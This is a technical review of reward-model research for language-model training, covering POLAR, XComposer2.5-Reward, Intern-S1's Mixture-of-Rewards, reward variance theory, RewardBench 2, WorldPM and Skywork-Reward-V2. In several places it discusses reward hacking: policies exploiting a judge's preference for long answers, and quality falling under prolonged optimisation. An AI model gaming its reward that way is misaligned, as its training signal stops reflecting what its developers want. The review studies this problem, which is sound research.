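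Imitating the references through SFT raised Qwen2.5-32B's AlpacaEval score from 37.3 to 75.5, more than nine tenths of the improvement that PPO achieved. SFT produced nearly four fifths of PPO's improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, but only a third for InternLM3. Most of the two Qwen models' AlpacaEval gains could therefore have come from copying the style of the references.

But imitation through SFT lowered some scores, which PPO avoided. InternLM3 fell from 77.6 to 68.2 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and from 13.7 to 5.8 on WildBench. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 24.3 to 2.8 on WildBench. SFT trains a policy to reproduce another model's text word by word, including reasoning that the policy may not be able to carry out itself. With PPO, the policy writes its own answers, and POLAR rewards those closest to the reference. This difference could explain why PPO improved chat without harming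 reasoning.

SFT is only one alternative, and Dou and colleagues give no learning rate or number of passes for it, so readers cannot judge whether they tuned it well. A closer comparison would be with another reward that uses the same references, but they tested one such reward, embedding similarity, only on preference pairs and not in PPO. They also gave the references to the ordinary reward models, but in a prompt that asked the assistant to provide its "own unique response". These models had never been trained to use a reference, and the wording might even have led them to give lower scores to answers that resembled it.

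The most obvious missing comparison is with a judge model that reads the reference and grades the policy's answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) suggests that such a judge would be a strong competitor. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended prompts with several sources of reward. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, the policy scored 22.4 before training, 25.4 and 26.4 after training with two ordinary 8B reward models, and 32.7 after training with a prompted copy of Qwen3-8B as the judge. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the policy trained with the judge beat the better of the two trained with reward models by only half a point. The paper also includes a prompt for a judge that sees a reference answer, so the comparison with POLAR would be easy to set up. POLAR would probably still need less compute to run, because it outputs a score without generating text.

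The need for references also limits where POLAR is useful. A developer with a small model can buy reference answers from a better one, but a laboratory whose model is already the best available has to pay people to write them or pick them from its own model's answers. Dou and colleagues acknowledge the expense and hope to reduce the number of references needed. Their experiments do not test whether POLAR can help a policy surpass the models that wrote its references.

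### Scaling

Dou and colleagues trained five smaller versions of POLAR, with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, to see how the pretraining loss falls as the models grow. They fitted two power laws,

L = 0.9 N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 C^(−0.0342),

where L is the loss on held-out data, N the number of parameters and C the computation used in training. Both curves fit closely, with R² values of 0.989 and 0.991.

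The exponents are small. Ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by 9.3 per cent (a factor of 10^(−0.0425), or 0.907). Ten times as much computation reduces it by 7.6 per cent, so halving the loss would take about 600 million times as much computation.

The loss is easier to interpret as a probability. A model that guesses at random which of two answers came from the reference's author gives the right answer a probability of 50 per cent, which is a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. According to the first formula, the loss is 0.42 at 50 million parameters and 0.37 at 1 billion, or typical probabilities of about 66 and 69 per cent. For the 7B model, the formula predicts a loss of 0.34, or about 71 per cent.

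The two formulas give different losses for the same training run. Training a billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens, the most that Dou and colleagues used in these trials, takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual estimate. The first formula gives a loss of 0.37 for this run, and the second gives 0.48. Dou and colleagues do not explain the gap, but they may have used different validation data or counted computation differently for the two formulas. The gap does not affect the percentage reductions.

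A power law of this form also implies that the loss keeps falling towards zero, which is impossible for this task because two neighbouring checkpoints of InternLM3 may write almost identical text, and a short reference may reveal little about which model wrote it. The curve must flatten at some point, but five models spanning a factor of 20 in size cannot show where. The finished 7B model lies outside that range and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, 67 times the most used in the trials. Dou and colleagues show its loss falling steadily during training but do not compare the final value with the power law's prediction.

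More importantly, the laws describe how well POLAR recognises policies, not how much it improves them. The only evidence on improvement comes from the two finished sizes, and it is mixed. Moving from POLAR-1.8B to POLAR-7B added 3.6 points to Llama's average and 1.9 to Qwen2.5-32B's, but less than 0.6 to the other two. In the ablation on InternLM3-8B, the larger size helped the ordinary reward model by 2.1 points and POLAR by only 0.6, even though POLAR-7B also had almost four times as much pretraining data as POLAR-1.8B. The larger size seems to have provided some of the same benefit as pretraining. The ablation used only one policy, so this could be peculiar to InternLM3, but it does not support the idea that pretraining becomes more valuable as reward models grow.

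### How unfamiliar were the policies?

Dou and colleagues claim that POLAR generalises to situations outside its training data. The PPO experiment is a weak test of that claim, because POLAR's pretraining pool included three of the four policies and models closely related to the fourth.

A later run avoids most of this problem. In the POLAR code repository, InternLM reports results for Qwen3-8B, which was not in the pool, after training it with POLAR on a public data set of DeepSeek-R1 answers. Its scores rose on all 18 benchmarks, including from 87.2 to 95.4 on AlpacaEval, from 58.4 to 72.1 on WildBench and from 83.7 to 93.0 on MBPP, a test of short Python programs. The gains in competition mathematics were small, from 75.5 to 75.8 on the 2024 AIME problems and from 67.5 to 68.7 on the 2025 problems.

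The Qwen3-8B result is the best evidence that POLAR works on a policy it has not seen, and on one that reasons at length before it answers. But the pool included many earlier Qwen models, and InternLM doesn't report results for a rival reward model or for SFT on the same data. Qwen3-8B might have improved about as much with either.

InternLM also states that POLAR significantly reduces reward hacking, but neither the paper nor the repository tests this directly. A direct test would track the reward and an independent measure of quality throughout a long PPO run and find the point at which they diverge. The broad gains on the 20 benchmarks make severe hacking unlikely in these runs, but a single score at the end of training cannot show how close the policies came to it.

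The claim that POLAR needs far fewer labels than its rivals rests partly on Skywork-Reward-8B having used 40 million pairs, but the same appendix elsewhere gives 80,000. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also gives 80,000 for the second version of that model, so the larger number is probably a mistake and may belong to Skywork's later V2 series. Still, the ablation shows that POLAR makes better use of the same labels than an ordinary reward model.

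### Checks by other researchers

Peer review for NeurIPS 2025 may have improved the paper. Dou and colleagues' first version, posted in July 2025, appears to lack the comparisons with embeddings and with pretraining alone. It also reports only the better of two results for each rival, one with the reference and one without. In the revised version, Dou and colleagues add both comparisons, report both results for two of the rivals, and thank the anonymous reviewers. The additions include some of the most useful evidence against the simplest explanations of POLAR's results, but also evidence that weakens its headline figures.

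No independent replication of POLAR appears to have been published. Other researchers still use InternLM2-7B-Reward as a baseline, for example in *RightDiff* (2026) and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, but neither comparison includes POLAR. One likely reason is that most benchmarks supply only two answers and a label. POLAR also needs a reference, so testing it means altering the benchmark or writing new answers.

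An outside group could still check the most important result with a moderate amount of computing, because the pretrained models are public. Fine-tuning a 7B reward model takes about 8 processor-hours, with or without POLAR's pretraining. For each PPO run on one of the smaller policies, Dou and colleagues used 32 processors for about 48 hours, or roughly 1,500 processor-hours. Two such runs on a policy from outside the pool, one with each reward model, would give a first estimate of how much pretraining helps with an unfamiliar policy. The group would need its own labels and references, since InternLM's instructions describe the data format but don't say where to find the 150,000 rankings used for fine-tuning.

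## How did the laboratory use these reward models afterwards?

Shanghai AI Laboratory kept using learned reward models after InternLM2, but for a narrower range of tasks. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) extended reward modelling to images and video, using one model to score every kind of answer. In *Intern-S1* (August 2025), its report on the science model of that name, the laboratory used the reward model POLAR only for open-ended conversation and writing, and scored other tasks by checking whether the answer was correct. Neither report mentions conditional system prompts, or the fast and slow paths for repairing a reward model between rounds of PPO.

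### A reward model for images and video

Zang and colleagues started from InternLM-XComposer2.5, a vision-language model that uses the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 to process text. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a score, froze the parts that process images, and trained the rest on preference pairs.

Some of the pairs came from public collections, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the Safe RLHF project's data. Public collections contained few images and hardly any video, so the researchers made new pairs from their SFT data, which already had a good answer to each prompt. XComposer2.5 then wrote several more answers to each prompt. For questions about documents and charts, and for general questions, GPT-4o compared the new answers with the original one, and an answer it judged worse became the rejected half of a pair. For mathematics and instruction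 following, programs labelled the new answers by comparing them with known solutions.

In the pairs that GPT-4o judged, the preferred answer always came from the SFT data and the rejected one from XComposer2.5. A reward model could therefore lower its loss on these pairs by recognising XComposer2.5's writing, without judging the quality of the answer. POLAR is deliberately pretrained to do this kind of recognition, but here it would be a problem, because PPO would then reward the policy just for sounding less like XComposer2.5. The public pairs should limit the problem, but Zang and colleagues did not test for it.

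They also used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, without InternLM2's focal weight or barrier. To discourage padding, they deleted pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one.

On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 preference questions about images, their reward model scored 70.0 per cent, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 62.5 and GPT-4o at 62.4. Those figures give equal weight to three categories of very different sizes. When every question counts equally, the reward model scored 65.8, the same as GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 1.5 Pro's 67.2. Its lead came entirely from general questions, where it was right 84.7 per cent of the time and neither rival got much above 50. The published scores imply that these make up only about a seventh of the test. The reward model trailed Gemini on hallucination, by 62.5 to 72.5, and GPT-4o on reasoning, by 62.9 to 70.5. Zang and colleagues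 suggest that models which write out a verdict often declared a tie on the general questions, whereas a reward model almost always gives two answers different scores.

The text-only tests allow a comparison with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which uses the same language model:

| Test | InternLM2-7B-Reward | XComposer2.5-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 69.5 | 83.8 |
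| RewardBench: safety | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 94.5 | 90.0 |
| RM-Bench: chat | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| RM-Bench: code | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| RM-Bench: safety | 85.5 | 93.8 |

Zang and colleagues report overall scores of 88.6 on RewardBench and 68.8 on RM-Bench for the new model, compared with 87.6 and 67.1 for the older one. (InternLM's own figure for the older model on RewardBench is 86.6.) But the new model's scores on RM-Bench's four subjects average only 66.7, which would put it slightly behind the older model, while its scores on the three difficulty levels average 68.7. These two averages agree for every other model in the comparison, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong. The new model's RewardBench category scores average 88.1, which also differs from the reported overall score of 88.6.

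The overall scores also obscure large gains and losses in individual categories. The new model gained 14 points on hard chat but lost more than 15 in mathematics, even though its training data included mathematics pairs with reliable labels. Deleting the pairs with long preferred answers did not remove its preference for style. On the hard level of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted, it was right 47.4 per cent of the time and InternLM2-7B-Reward 45.1 per cent, both worse than guessing.

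### PPO, best-of-four sampling and data cleaning

Zang and colleagues then used the new reward model to train XComposer2.5 with PPO. Average rewards differed between tasks. The team prioritised prompts for conversation and instruction following, and included some on documents, mathematics and video to preserve other skills. As in InternLM2, they initialised the critic from the reward model.

The laboratory tested the resulting chat model on four sets of open-ended questions about images, and a judge model graded the answers. It also trained a second policy using a reward model whose data still included the pairs in which the preferred answer was long, and tried best-of-four sampling.

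| Chat model | Average tokens per answer | WildVision | MIA | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | not reported | 37.5 | 80.4 | 3.85 | 45.8 |
| After PPO | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| After PPO, long preferred answers kept | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |
| After PPO, best of four | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |

The pattern resembles that of the InternLM2 chat models. Scores from a judge model rose a lot, while scores on nine tests with short, fixed answers changed little. Five of those rose by at most 3.1 points, and four fell by at most 1.7.

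The second policy shows how one change to the reward model affects the trained policy, which the InternLM2 report did not measure. Keeping the long preferred answers made the policy's answers 32 per cent longer and raised its scores on all four tests. Zang and colleagues attributed the higher scores to the judge's preference for longer answers. They released the policy with the shorter answers because they cared more about users than about benchmark scores, but they had no user ratings to confirm that choice.

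In the same experiment, an extra 87 tokens per answer added only 1.6 points on WildVision, whereas PPO had added 37.1. By this rough comparison, length is unlikely to explain most of the improvement from PPO, although the first tokens added to a terse answer may raise the score more than later ones. Zang and colleagues did not report the length of XComposer2.5's answers before PPO, which makes the effect of length harder to judge.

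Best-of-four sampling raised all four scores while making answers only 3 per cent longer, so the reward model must have been selecting for something besides length that the judge scored highly. GPT-4o labelled part of the reward model's training data, and the researchers name it as an example of the judges in these tests, so some of the agreement between the reward model and the judge may come from GPT-4o's role in both.

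There is much less evidence on data cleaning. Zang and colleagues scored existing collections of image and video training data and report a strong correlation between low scores and examples with faults such as invented details, empty answers and questions that do not match the image. They show some of these examples, with the errors explained by human experts, but do not give a correlation coefficient or say how many low-scoring examples were sound. They also did not train a model on the cleaned data to see whether it improved.

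### Intern-S1's Mixture-of-Rewards

Intern-S1 is a much larger model, with 241 billion parameters, about 28 billion of them active per token. The laboratory built it on Alibaba's Qwen3 and continued its pretraining on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. It then applied SFT, using answers picked as the best of several for qualities such as accuracy, fluency and safety. The developers do not say which model or program picked the answers.

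They then ran reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task at once. They call the combination of reward sources Mixture-of-Rewards:

| Kind of task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Puzzles and exercises in logic, cryptography, physics, chemistry and medicine | Automatic checks in InternBootcamp, the software that generates the problems |
| Mathematics, science and image questions with known answers | Fixed rules, combined with CompassVerifier, a language model that checks answers |
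| Instruction following | Checks of whether the answer obeys the instruction |
| Open-ended conversation and creative writing | POLAR-7B |

The IFEval score of InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter chat model had fallen during RLHF with a single learned reward model. Intern-S1's developers instead rewarded their model directly for following instructions. They chose prompts on which the SFT model succeeded in 20 to 80 per cent of 64 attempts, and they report that instruction following kept improving. They do not give scores from before and after this stage, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The finished model scored 86.7 on IFEval, compared with 85.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B.

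The developers added CompassVerifier because a fixed rule for checking answers may reject a correct one because of its format. They also rewrote some multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank questions, since a policy can earn rewards on multiple-choice questions by guessing.

For conversation, the developers of Intern-S1 used POLAR much as Dou and colleagues had, with the same kinds of prompts and references. Intern-S1 produces reasoning before its answer, but the developers gave POLAR only the final answer, so POLAR could not reward or penalise the reasoning directly.

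### Putting the rewards on one scale

An automatic check gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whereas POLAR's scores have no fixed scale. The *Intern-S1* report describes Mixture-of-Rewards as turning all these rewards into one number, but gives no formula. During training, the policy generates eight answers to each prompt. Answers with a positive advantage, meaning they did better than expected, count as positive examples, and the rest count as negative. The policy learns to reproduce the positive examples, as in SFT, and a policy-gradient loss makes the negative ones less likely.

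Suppose the expected reward is the average score of a prompt's answers, and take four answers for simplicity. On a mathematics question they score 1, 1, 0 and 0, averaging 0.5. On a chat prompt POLAR scores them −1.3, −2.0, −6.7 and −7.1, averaging about −4.3. In both cases, the policy learns to imitate the two answers above the average and avoid the two below it. Adding 100 to all of POLAR's scores, or multiplying them by 10, would not change which answers the policy imitates. The method also compares scores only within one prompt and one reference, the only kind of comparison that POLAR's training supports.

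The scale could still affect the negative examples, because their loss includes the size of the advantage. In the mathematics example, the two wrong answers have advantages of −0.5 each, while the two poor chat answers have −2.4 and −2.8. Without rescaling, the poor chat answers would affect training about five times as strongly as the wrong mathematics answers. The developers do not say how they calculated the advantage or whether they rescaled it.

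Splitting answers into positive and negative examples also discards information about their absolute quality. The policy learns to imitate the best answers to a chat prompt even if all of them are poor, and to avoid the worst even if all of them are good. For tasks with checkable answers, the developers removed groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, but POLAR's scores have no cut-off between good and bad answers that would allow the same filtering for chat.

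The training objective has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Its KL term instead compares the policy with a recent version of itself, on selected tokens only, to keep its answers varied. Training therefore did less to limit the effect of POLAR's errors than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty would. The developers don't report correcting POLAR during the 600 training steps or testing for reward hacking.

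They also report no experiment on the rewards themselves. One experiment tests the filtering of training problems, but only on mathematics problems and with a different model, Qwen2.5-32B. Another tests the term that keeps answers varied. They claim leading results with a tenth of the reinforcement learning time of a recent project, but credit this to the rewards, the training algorithm and the computing infrastructure together.

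The benchmark scores do not show how much POLAR contributed either. Intern-S1 scored 77.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 86.0 on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, compared with 71.1 and 81.5 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. But the extra pretraining could account for much of the difference, and POLAR did not score questions of this kind. None of the eight general benchmarks tests open-ended conversation, which is what the developers used POLAR for. Intern-S1 is therefore good evidence that the laboratory trusted POLAR with a large model, but it adds almost no evidence that POLAR works.

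### The models of 2026

The laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a successor with a trillion parameters, on 4 February 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The discussion of reinforcement learning in the technical report, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), deals with numerical precision. It does not name the source of the rewards or mention POLAR or Mixture-of-Rewards. The developers may have kept both, since for other parts of the training they describe only what they changed.

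The report gives a formula for the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The formula doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so their scale matters for good answers as well as bad ones. With the invented scores above, the best chat answer would have an advantage of about 4.0 and a correct mathematics answer 0.67. Chat answers would therefore dominate training that combined POLAR with automatic checks unless the rewards were rescaled, and the report doesn't describe a rescaling step.

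Intern-S1-Pro's developers used something similar to conditional prompts in the language model itself, whereas InternLM2 used them only in the reward model. Scientific data and ordinary text conflicted during training, so the developers put a different system prompt in front of each, a method they call System Prompt Isolation. They write that this reduced conflicts and made training more stable, but they did not publish a comparison.

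*Intern-S2-Preview* (August 2026) presents a family of models for multi-step scientific work that uses tools. It describes reinforcement learning across many tasks "under verifiable objectives", followed by training on coding and computer-terminal tasks whose results a program can verify. Verifiable objectives suit problems with a definite answer, and they reduce the need for a learned reward model.

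The developers also trained separate expert policies for reasoning and tool use, then combined them through on-policy distillation. In this method, a model generates its own answers and learns from how the experts would have continued them. Unlike InternLM2's single policy, each expert can learn from its own rewards, but the developers have to resolve the conflicts when they merge the experts.

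## What makes a reward model generalise?

A reward model can generalise in three ways. It can correctly rank answers to tasks its training data did not cover, and answers from policies its training data did not include. Its scores can also remain a good guide to quality while PPO trains a policy to raise them. Each needs its own test, because a reward model can pass one and fail another.

Preference benchmarks test new tasks as long as their prompts are new. About 70 per cent of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* are previously unreleased questions from users. In most of its categories, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

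To test whether a reward model generalises to new policies, researchers need answers from a policy left out of its training data. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, gave lower ratings than people did to two video generators absent from its training data, and higher ratings to two that it had trained on. In the preference benchmarks the paper examined, knowing which generator made each video was enough to predict 74 to 78 per cent of the labels. A reward model can therefore do well on such a benchmark by recognising the generators.

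Testing whether a reward model stays reliable under optimisation requires training a policy against it and measuring the policy's quality independently throughout the run, for example with the "gold" rewards that Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues used. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a specially trained judge model reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained against the untrained version of the same judge scored 542. A single measurement at step 460 would therefore have favoured the untrained judge, although the trained one had produced the better policy earlier.

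### Why preference accuracy predicts training results poorly

Preference accuracy weights every test pair equally, whereas PPO trains the policy towards the answers with the highest scores. If a reward model wrongly gives its top score to one answer in a thousand, such answers appear in only 0.2 per cent of random pairs, so correcting the error would raise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. PPO could still make those answers common. Benchmarks also use answers from policies other than the one being trained, and accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

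Frick and colleagues reported in 2024 that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Similarly, in the POLAR ablation, pretraining improved the policy trained against the 7B reward model without changing the reward model's accuracy.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a cleaner example. The researchers built a reward model for images by training a small output layer to score a caption from the web above an altered version of it. Two such layers, trained on separate halves of the same set of alterations, tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging invented details. Retraining the layer on the policy's own answers, labelled by an automatic verifier, reduced invented details in the policy's captions by 5.1 points but lowered the reward model's score on every benchmark. *Unsupervised Process Reward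 Models* (2026) likewise concludes that accuracy doesn't fully predict usefulness. Its reward model, which scores each step of a solution, helped in training even though it didn't locate every mistake precisely.

### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why the size of the gaps between scores matters. The paper defines reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over a particular policy's answers to a prompt. It is low when the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

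Take a policy that writes one of three answers, and two reward models whose scores can range from −1 to 1:

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | True quality | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| B | 40% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly and has a reward variance of 0.00022. The other model, whose reward variance is 0.138, gets B and C the wrong way round.

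The policy computes its probabilities from a number attached to each answer, called a logit. In the simplest form of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, training changes an answer's logit in proportion to

π(y) (r(y) − average reward).

For answer A, this is 0.2 × (0.04 − 0.016) ≈ 0.005 with the accurate model and 0.2 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.144 with the less accurate one. After one update of size 1, the average true quality of the policy's answers rises from 0.400 to 0.402 with the accurate model and to 0.420 with the less accurate one.

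The less accurate model's mistake does little harm here because it still ranks the best answer first. If it gave C the top score, the same strong signal would quickly make the policy worse.

Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 25 would solve the problem in this example. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale, so low variance in their results means a model separates a policy's likely answers less than other reward models do. Some algorithms divide the rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which restores the strength of the signal but amplifies any noise. InternLM2's version of PPO did not rescale rewards this way, and its barrier penalty did not guarantee a wide spread of scores.

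The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least on the order of V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. The variances in the example differ by a factor of about 600, so the minimum time is about eight and a half times as long for the accurate model. Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate one gives a high score to one good answer. Since reward variance also depends on the policy, the best reward model for one policy can be nearly useless for another. These last two proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate logit for every answer, and all the proofs assume exact gradients, which real training runs don't have.

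To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with the algorithm RLOO. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgment. They trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training prompts came with answers from the policy itself. A sixth used ArmoRM's own rankings with the gaps between scores compressed. The table leaves out two of the five:

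| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training answers from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The reward model trained without any answers from the policy scores well on the usual kind of test, at 76.2 per cent, but its score is more than 17 points lower on the answers it would have to judge during the policy's training.

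The compressed version of ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training the policy on one of the trained reward models raised its ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. After the first pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. An average of the two predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

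Accuracy still matters, especially in longer runs. With the less accurate reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. The best of the four reward models differed between policies. All the policies had 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

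### Choosing a reward model from a benchmark

In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Benchmarks should therefore predict best-of-n results better than they predict PPO results, and *RewardBench 2* found that they do.

They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The average result had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training:

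| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy's own lineage, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| From the policy's own lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Deliberately bad, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

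The benchmark separated the bad reward models from the decent ones but could not rank the decent ones. Among the nine in the first row, a 19-point difference on the benchmark corresponded to almost no difference after PPO, and the second-lowest scorer produced the best policy. The highest scorer of all 17 reward models was also the best at picking answers, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

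Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy come from the same base model, so even closely related models can be a poor match. The researchers do not establish why, but in a separate test with 977 prompts and answers from eight models, they found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the finished reward model.

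Shanghai AI Laboratory started InternLM2's reward model from its own SFT model, so the reward model and the policy shared a lineage. People who download InternLM2-Reward to train a Llama or Qwen policy don't have that match. When Dou and colleagues trained four policies against the 20B reward model, only InternLM3 did not get worse outside general chat, and lineage could be part of the reason. But the PPO experiment in *RewardBench 2* used a single starting policy, and other results conflict with a strict rule about lineage.

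### More preference data

The most direct way to prepare a reward model for new tasks is to train it on far more preferences. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users vote on replies, and treated the reply with more net votes in each pair as the better one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

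Models trained on StackExchange votes learned to judge more than StackExchange replies. In a preliminary trial, a 7B model trained only on the mathematics site scored 83.3 on RewardBench, compared with 84.4 for one trained on all the sites. Both did much better than models trained on votes from Reddit or Quora, so the source of the data mattered more than the range of subjects.

How much the larger runs helped depended on the kind of judgement:

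- **Spotting flawed answers.** The loss fell steadily with more data at all three sizes, on tests where the worse answer contains a planted error or wanders off the topic.
- **Questions with a right answer.** The 72B model improved on all six tests, including code, mathematics and graduate-level science. The 7B model improved on some and got worse on others, and the 1.5B model improved on none.
- **Matters of taste.** More data brought no lasting improvement at any size. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators and labels from GPT-4.

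The lack of progress on taste is the main weakness of this approach, because developers most need a learned reward model for taste. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the tests. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while many of the human and model labellers still favoured long, formatted answers. Early in training, a model picked the better reply about 82 per cent of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57 per cent when it was the shorter. Accuracy then rose steadily when the shorter reply was better and held when the longer one was.

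When Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help. The results on the trained annotators' ratings are especially hard to attribute to style, since the adjustment barely changed them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the question remains open, and they think progress on taste will depend more on better annotation than on more data of this kind.

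The forum training also helped the model learn from ordinary preference data. After fine-tuning on 7,000 human-labelled pairs, the 72B model chose the right solution to a mathematics problem 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent for a model without the forum training. The gap was smaller with the largest of the three fine-tuning sets, where the models scored 83.0 and 79.4 per cent. Safety did not improve consistently.

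Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter policy against reward models with and without the forum stage. With the forum stage, the policy scored between 1 and 8 points higher on the company's own tests, but only 0.1 higher on AlpacaEval, where both versions were already near 91. They do not report how quality changed during the run. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with WorldPM-72B were weaker than those trained with POLAR.

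### Better labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, argue that public preference data are plentiful but unreliable. When they trained a reward model on nearly all the popular public sets together, it averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single set. They therefore focused on checking labels. They kept 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million and used them to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

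In the first of two stages, annotators checked a small set of pairs and could use search engines, run code and consult language models. The team trained a reward model and looked for checked pairs that it ranked wrongly or with little confidence. For each, they retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved eight if the reward model was wrong, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, if it gave the right choice a probability p above ½. At p = 0.9, that is one pair. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The team repeated this process eight times and gathered about a million pairs.

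Unlike InternLM2's focal loss, which also concentrates on hard pairs, the Skywork procedure has such pairs labelled again before training on more of them.

In the second stage, the team processed the rest of the pool automatically. They kept a pair if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

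An experiment on the first stage isolates the value of human checking. The scores are averages over several benchmarks:

| Treatment of the data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by models, with no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, and reversing labels that seemed wrong | 73.0 | 83.0 |

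The annotation procedure also mattered. In a separate test, labels made under the full procedure raised the average by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers. Fewer than 20 annotators produced roughly 100,000 labels over about nine months, at a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a week.

The finished 8B model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, and InternLM2-20B-Reward averaged 67.1. Because the pool came from more than 40 public sources, some of its prompts may overlap with older benchmarks. RewardBench 2 is a better check because most of its prompts were unreleased. The 8B model ranked first on it with 84.1.

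Liu and colleagues also trained two policies by reinforcement learning. On an average of four chat tests, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 33.2 after SFT to 40.9, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.0 to 52.3. With the older 27B Skywork reward model, the policies reached 34.4 and 49.0. A Llama-based reward model produced the best Qwen result, and a Qwen-based one raised the Llama policy to 38.2, so a difference in lineage did not prevent large gains. This may be because the new data cover more kinds of answer, or because chat scores respond differently from scores on the skill tests in *RewardBench 2*.

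The main weakness is the lack of evidence about prolonged optimisation. Best-of-n results kept improving as n grew on almost every task, which is encouraging, but selecting from a policy's existing answers puts less optimisation pressure on the reward model than training the policy to write new ones. The four chat tests would also not detect the kind of damage to coding and mathematics that the InternLM2 reward models caused.

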